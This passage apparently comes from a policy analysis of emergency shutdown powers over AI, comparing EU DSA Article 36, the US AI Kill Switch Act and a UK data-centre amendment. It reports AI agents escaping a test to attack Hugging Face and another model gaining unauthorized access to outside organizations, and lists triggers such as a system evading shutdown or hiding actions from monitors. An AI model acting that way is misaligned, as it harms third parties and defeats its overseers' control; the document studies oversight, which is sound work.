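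The Commission takes a wider view of its powers and told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this, because the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. The Commission's case seems stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month, than for the unreleased model. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the EU would have no powers over a model before its release, when an accident like this one can happen.

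The Commission might still have some leverage over testing, because a company that hopes to sell its next model in Europe has a reason to cooperate. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. But the company had not reported a May incident in which its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the AI Act required a report.

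The Commission's inquiries also cover Anthropic, one of whose models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which became public in October. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, market removal and fines follow where necessary.

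On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office could open formal proceedings that month, although the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Almost five months after the attack, the Commission is still mainly asking questions and does not appear to have ordered an evaluation, a restriction or an interim measure. This is slow, but it is weak evidence of how the Commission would handle an emergency, because the attack was over before anyone in Brussels could have acted.

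### The American order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government moved much faster in June 2026. Most of what follows comes from Perez's account. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, through a program it ran with the government.

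Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders and Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The government has not published the directive or said which law it relied on. According to Anthropic, the directive cited "national security authorities". The government justified it by pointing to a demonstrated way around the safeguards, but did not disclose a specific finding about the danger to national security. An executive order on AI from the week before provided no basis for the directive and expressly did not authorize mandatory approval of new models.

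Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and the government allowed access to resume in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic might have fixed the problem without an order, but the government could not be sure of that on 12 June. A fast order was reasonable if the method was as dangerous as officials seem to have believed, but if Anthropic was right about it, millions of people went without a useful tool for little benefit. Outsiders cannot tell which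 is true, because the government has not published its evidence.

The Commission would have found it harder to do the same thing under its current powers. It could not have used Article 36, because neither model was a designated service. To order an interim measure, it would have needed a prima facie finding that Anthropic had infringed the AI Act, probably by failing to reduce a systemic risk. Anthropic's argument that the method was narrow and already known would then have been relevant to whether the order was lawful. The Commission would also have had to name its legal basis and give reasons, which Anthropic could have contested in court.

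In the same month, US officials also got OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6 without ordering it to. OpenAI agreed under protest to the government's request, which rested only on voluntary agreements between the two. As with the Commission's letters to platforms in 2023, there was no formal decision for a court to review.

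## What would have to change for Article 36 to work for AI?

Two proposals from the summer of 2026, one American and one British, would create emergency powers over AI. Their drafters faced many of the same choices as Article 36's drafters. Neither text mentions the DSA, and no AI proposal appears to cite Article 36 as its template, so any resemblance probably comes from the similar problems they address.

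### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The details below come from the sponsors' draft, which is dated 13 July, before that admission. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, Lieu and Moran also pointed to the June order against Anthropic.

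The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system running, cut off users and suspend particular accounts.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened outside testing:

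1. Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

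The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent. The order would have to be proportionate and could go as far as a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance.

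A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. After notice and a hearing, defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of defiance could cost as much as the system had earned in a year.

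In August, Lieu said he wanted the bill passed "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber.

### The British data centre amendment

The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the British proposal, new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI worked with him on it, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other sponsors, including two Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru.

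The clause would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network or computer system, and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". That term means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

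Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. The data centre could reopen only after a review of what had gone wrong and steps to prevent a repeat.

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the American order. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Melanie Ward, a Labour supporter, told MPs that any operator who received a direction could go straight to the High Court. But the text provides that right only when officials use enforcement powers, such as closing premises. An operator who simply obeyed the direction would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

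The minister replied that the bill already lets the government direct regulated organizations when a compromised system, or the threat of one, endangers national security. The government could then tell an organization to "cease using and isolate an AI model". Sobel asked for a meeting, and the bill does not appear to include the clause. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, but there is no sign that the Lords has adopted them.

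The UK government has proposed a different power. Under UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), ministers could order organizations that provide essential services to stop using a particular supplier's products if those products threatened national security. The supplier would not have to have broken any law or be based in Britain. The amendments don't mention AI, but their wording seems broad enough to cover AI models.

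### The three designs compared

| | Article 36 | AI Kill Switch Act | New clause 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat | One of four incidents has occurred | AI has helped compromise a system, with catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The Commission, on the Board's recommendation | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| Who must act | Very large platforms and search engines | Large commercial AI companies | Data centre operators |
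| Who picks the measure | The company | The Secretary | Secretary of State |
| Duration | Three months, with a possible extension | No limit | No limit, but conditions for reopening |
| Publicity | Published decision | Report to Congress, notice to users | Report to Parliament within seven days |
| Review | EU courts | The Secretary, then a federal court | High Court, for enforcement action |
| Preparation | None required | Ability to shut down | Equipment, secure line and drills |

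### What should count as an AI emergency?

The definition of a crisis is probably the part of Article 36 that suits AI best. It doesn't require that anyone has broken the law or been harmed yet, and a model that helped people attack hospitals could clearly threaten public security. But the threat must affect the EU or significant parts of it, so an attack on a single company might not count.

Such a broad definition gives the Commission wide discretion. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) argues that EU law reserves political choices for the legislature, such as how to balance interests in a controversial field or when to allow serious interference with fundamental rights. In one of Palumbo's examples, the legislature should decide which powers coast guards have to restrict the liberty of people they intercept at sea. The systemic-risk rules in the DSA and the AI Act leave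 terms such as "public security" and "public health" undefined, so companies and the Commission make political choices when they apply them.

Article 36 relies on the same two terms, though Palumbo does not discuss it. The DSA Observatory also thinks the article's vague definitions give the Commission a lot of power. This objection would be stronger for AI, because someone would have to decide how much danger justifies taking away a tool that hundreds of millions of people use, and legislators have not settled that.

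Precise thresholds would leave less to officials' discretion, but they can miss serious cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five cases called for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no response. The paper also examines existing laws. California's SB 53 uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. The EU AI Act's wording, "serious harm to a person's health", is instead too vague to give developers anything they can measure.

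Gomez and colleagues also argue against always waiting for confirmed harm, because a developer may see its model helping someone with a biological weapon but can't see what that person does next. They propose a short list of events that should be escalated whether or not anyone has been hurt. Countries already have to report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization on this principle.

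This is limited evidence for a shutdown power, since the team tested its own criteria on ten incidents it had chosen. The criteria are also for deciding when to escalate an incident, where a false alarm does fairly little harm. Withdrawing a popular model by mistake would do far more, so the list of events that justify a shutdown should be shorter.

The AI Kill Switch Act's casualty threshold is too rigid because nine deaths would not meet it. Its loss-of-control clause is so vague that, read literally, it could cover a chatbot that flatters people to get better ratings.

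An emergency law for AI would work better if it combined a short list of specific events with a general clause like Article 36's. Legislators could list the theft of a powerful model's weights, a model resisting shutdown, or a model helping to build a weapon that could kill thousands. They would then be making the political choice themselves in those cases, which would answer much of Palumbo's objection. The general clause would cover emergencies that nobody foresaw, and using it should require more approval because it leaves more to the Commission's judgment.

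### Can the Board vote fast enough?

A 48-hour vote is quick for 27 national regulators but slow for an AI incident, because a group of AI agents could do a great deal of damage in that time. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 in June. Another problem is that the Board's members regulate online platforms, and many of them may know little about testing models.

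The American bill makes a fast response possible by letting one cabinet member decide, but civil society groups opposed that sort of unilateral power in the first draft of Article 36. It would be better to let the Commission act at once and have the Board vote within 48 hours. The measure would lapse if the Board did not approve it.

The British government's amendments use a similar device. Parliament would normally have to approve the regulations that specify who can receive an order about a supplier. In urgent cases, ministers could make them immediately, but the regulations would expire after 28 days, not counting parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them.

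Regulators might hesitate to overrule the Commission during an emergency, so a vote after it acts is a weaker check than a vote beforehand. But the Commission would know when it acted that it would still need a majority to keep the measure in force.

### When the company cannot or will not stop its model

Article 36 lets the company choose the measures, which on social media helps protect free expression. Letting AI companies choose also makes sense because they usually understand their models better than anyone in government. For example, a ministry could hardly have designed the filter that Anthropic trained in June.

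However, Article 36 depends on the company being able to work out how its service is contributing to the crisis. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, according to Perez. A company in that position might honestly but wrongly report that it had nothing to do with the emergency. Another might know about the danger but disagree with officials about how serious it was, and under Article 36 the Commission could only tell it to review its measures.

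For AI, the company should choose a measure first, but within hours, and the Commission should be able to impose one if the company's choice fails. The American bill includes a useful range of options for officials to consider when they write the detailed rules: slowing a system down, switching off one capability, suspending the whole system, or moving the people who depend on it to an earlier version. Officials would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

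Legal authority is not enough if nobody has built a way to stop the system, and Perez offers some evidence that this is a common problem. Perez took about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had two language models from different laboratories classify each one independently under rules fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis.

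Perez also looked at what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible. It was mostly legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents.

The 80% can't be read as a failure rate for emergency stops, because a system stopped before it does any harm may never enter the database, and a report of harm may not mention that someone later switched the system off. Two language models can also make the same mistakes, especially when judging whether a stop would have been possible. The difference between chatbots and agents is more useful. It makes sense because a company can usually block a chatbot's answers more easily than it can halt an agent already working on other people's computers.

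If that is right, an AI version of Article 36 would need a duty to prepare, which the original lacks. Both of the 2026 proposals include one, but most existing rules do not. Of the forty documents Perez surveyed, only seven had binding requirements on stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when to restart.

### Models inside a company, and copies outside it

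The DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users suits platforms, because a post does more harm when more people see it. But it makes little sense for AI models, which can do harm without many users. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack had no public users.

The American thresholds, based on computing costs and revenue, are closer to what matters. A company that qualifies because of its public products could probably also receive an order about an unreleased model. But a laboratory that spent billions on training and had not yet sold anything would be exempt.

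The exception for testing is a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that no covered incident had occurred. The government would answer that the agents had left the controlled environment that is part of the bill's definition of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. An AI version of Article 36 should state that testing is no longer exempt once the model reaches outside systems.

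Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. The developer can stop offering a model but cannot delete copies already downloaded, so an order would have to go to whoever is running them. The British proposals are better designed for this. New clause 12 could cover a copy in a British data centre, and the government's directions could make a hospital or power company stop using one. Neither would stop a criminal with a copy on a private computer, or a data centre in a country that refused to help.

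Shutting down a whole data centre would also hurt customers who had nothing to do with the emergency. Sobel himself quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation", according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The order should go to the AI company first, and to the data centre only if the company cannot or will not act.

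### When can the model come back?

Article 36's three-month limit is too long for some AI emergencies and too short for others. If a company could fix its model in two weeks, a three-month shutdown would be excessive, especially if competitors were releasing new models in the meantime. But a model's dangerous abilities do not fade the way an epidemic does, so a model that could help someone build a weapon in March could still do so in June.

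The decision should therefore state what the company must show before it can restart, for example that a new filter blocks the dangerous method in independent tests. New clause 12 has a version of this rule. The American bill has neither an expiry date nor conditions for restarting, so a company might comply for months without knowing how to end the order. A time limit would still be a useful backstop. The measure might expire after two or three weeks unless the Commission showed the Board that the danger remained.

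Article 36's rule on publicity would also need an exception. Publishing exactly how people got around a model's safeguards would help others do the same. The British government's amendments require a public notice that summarizes the order and the reasons for it, but let ministers leave out anything that would harm national security. For AI, the full reasons should at least go to the company and the court. Otherwise officials could use secrecy to hide a weak case.

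### The June order under Article 36

Suppose that in June 2026 the United States had an exact copy of Article 36, extended to AI models, with a board of state regulators. On 12 June, officials learn of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and ask the board for a recommendation. The board votes by 14 June, and the government then adopts and publishes a decision.

The first difference is the delay of up to two days. The second is that officials would have had to explain why the method posed a serious threat and how Anthropic's models contributed significantly to it. Anthropic could have made its argument about comparable public models in its own assessment and later in court. The company said it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set by law. This procedure would have come much closer to that than an unpublished directive.

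The third difference is that Anthropic would have chosen the remedy. It would probably have trained the same filter and might have blocked more cybersecurity requests in the meantime. Most people could have kept using Fable 5, and the cyber-defenders could have kept Mythos 5. But if the method was as dangerous as officials believed, people could have gone on exploiting it for days or weeks, and the government could not have ordered Anthropic to withdraw the models.

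The two 2026 proposals would not clearly have authorized the June order either. New clause 12 requires a compromised system, and nobody had publicly identified one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have had to argue that a model pursued a goal its developer did not intend when it answered a forbidden question. That argument would be weak, particularly if the only known examples came from testing. Of the three, Article 36 has the most suitable trigger for a danger that has not yet caused harm, but it gives officials the least power to stop that danger.
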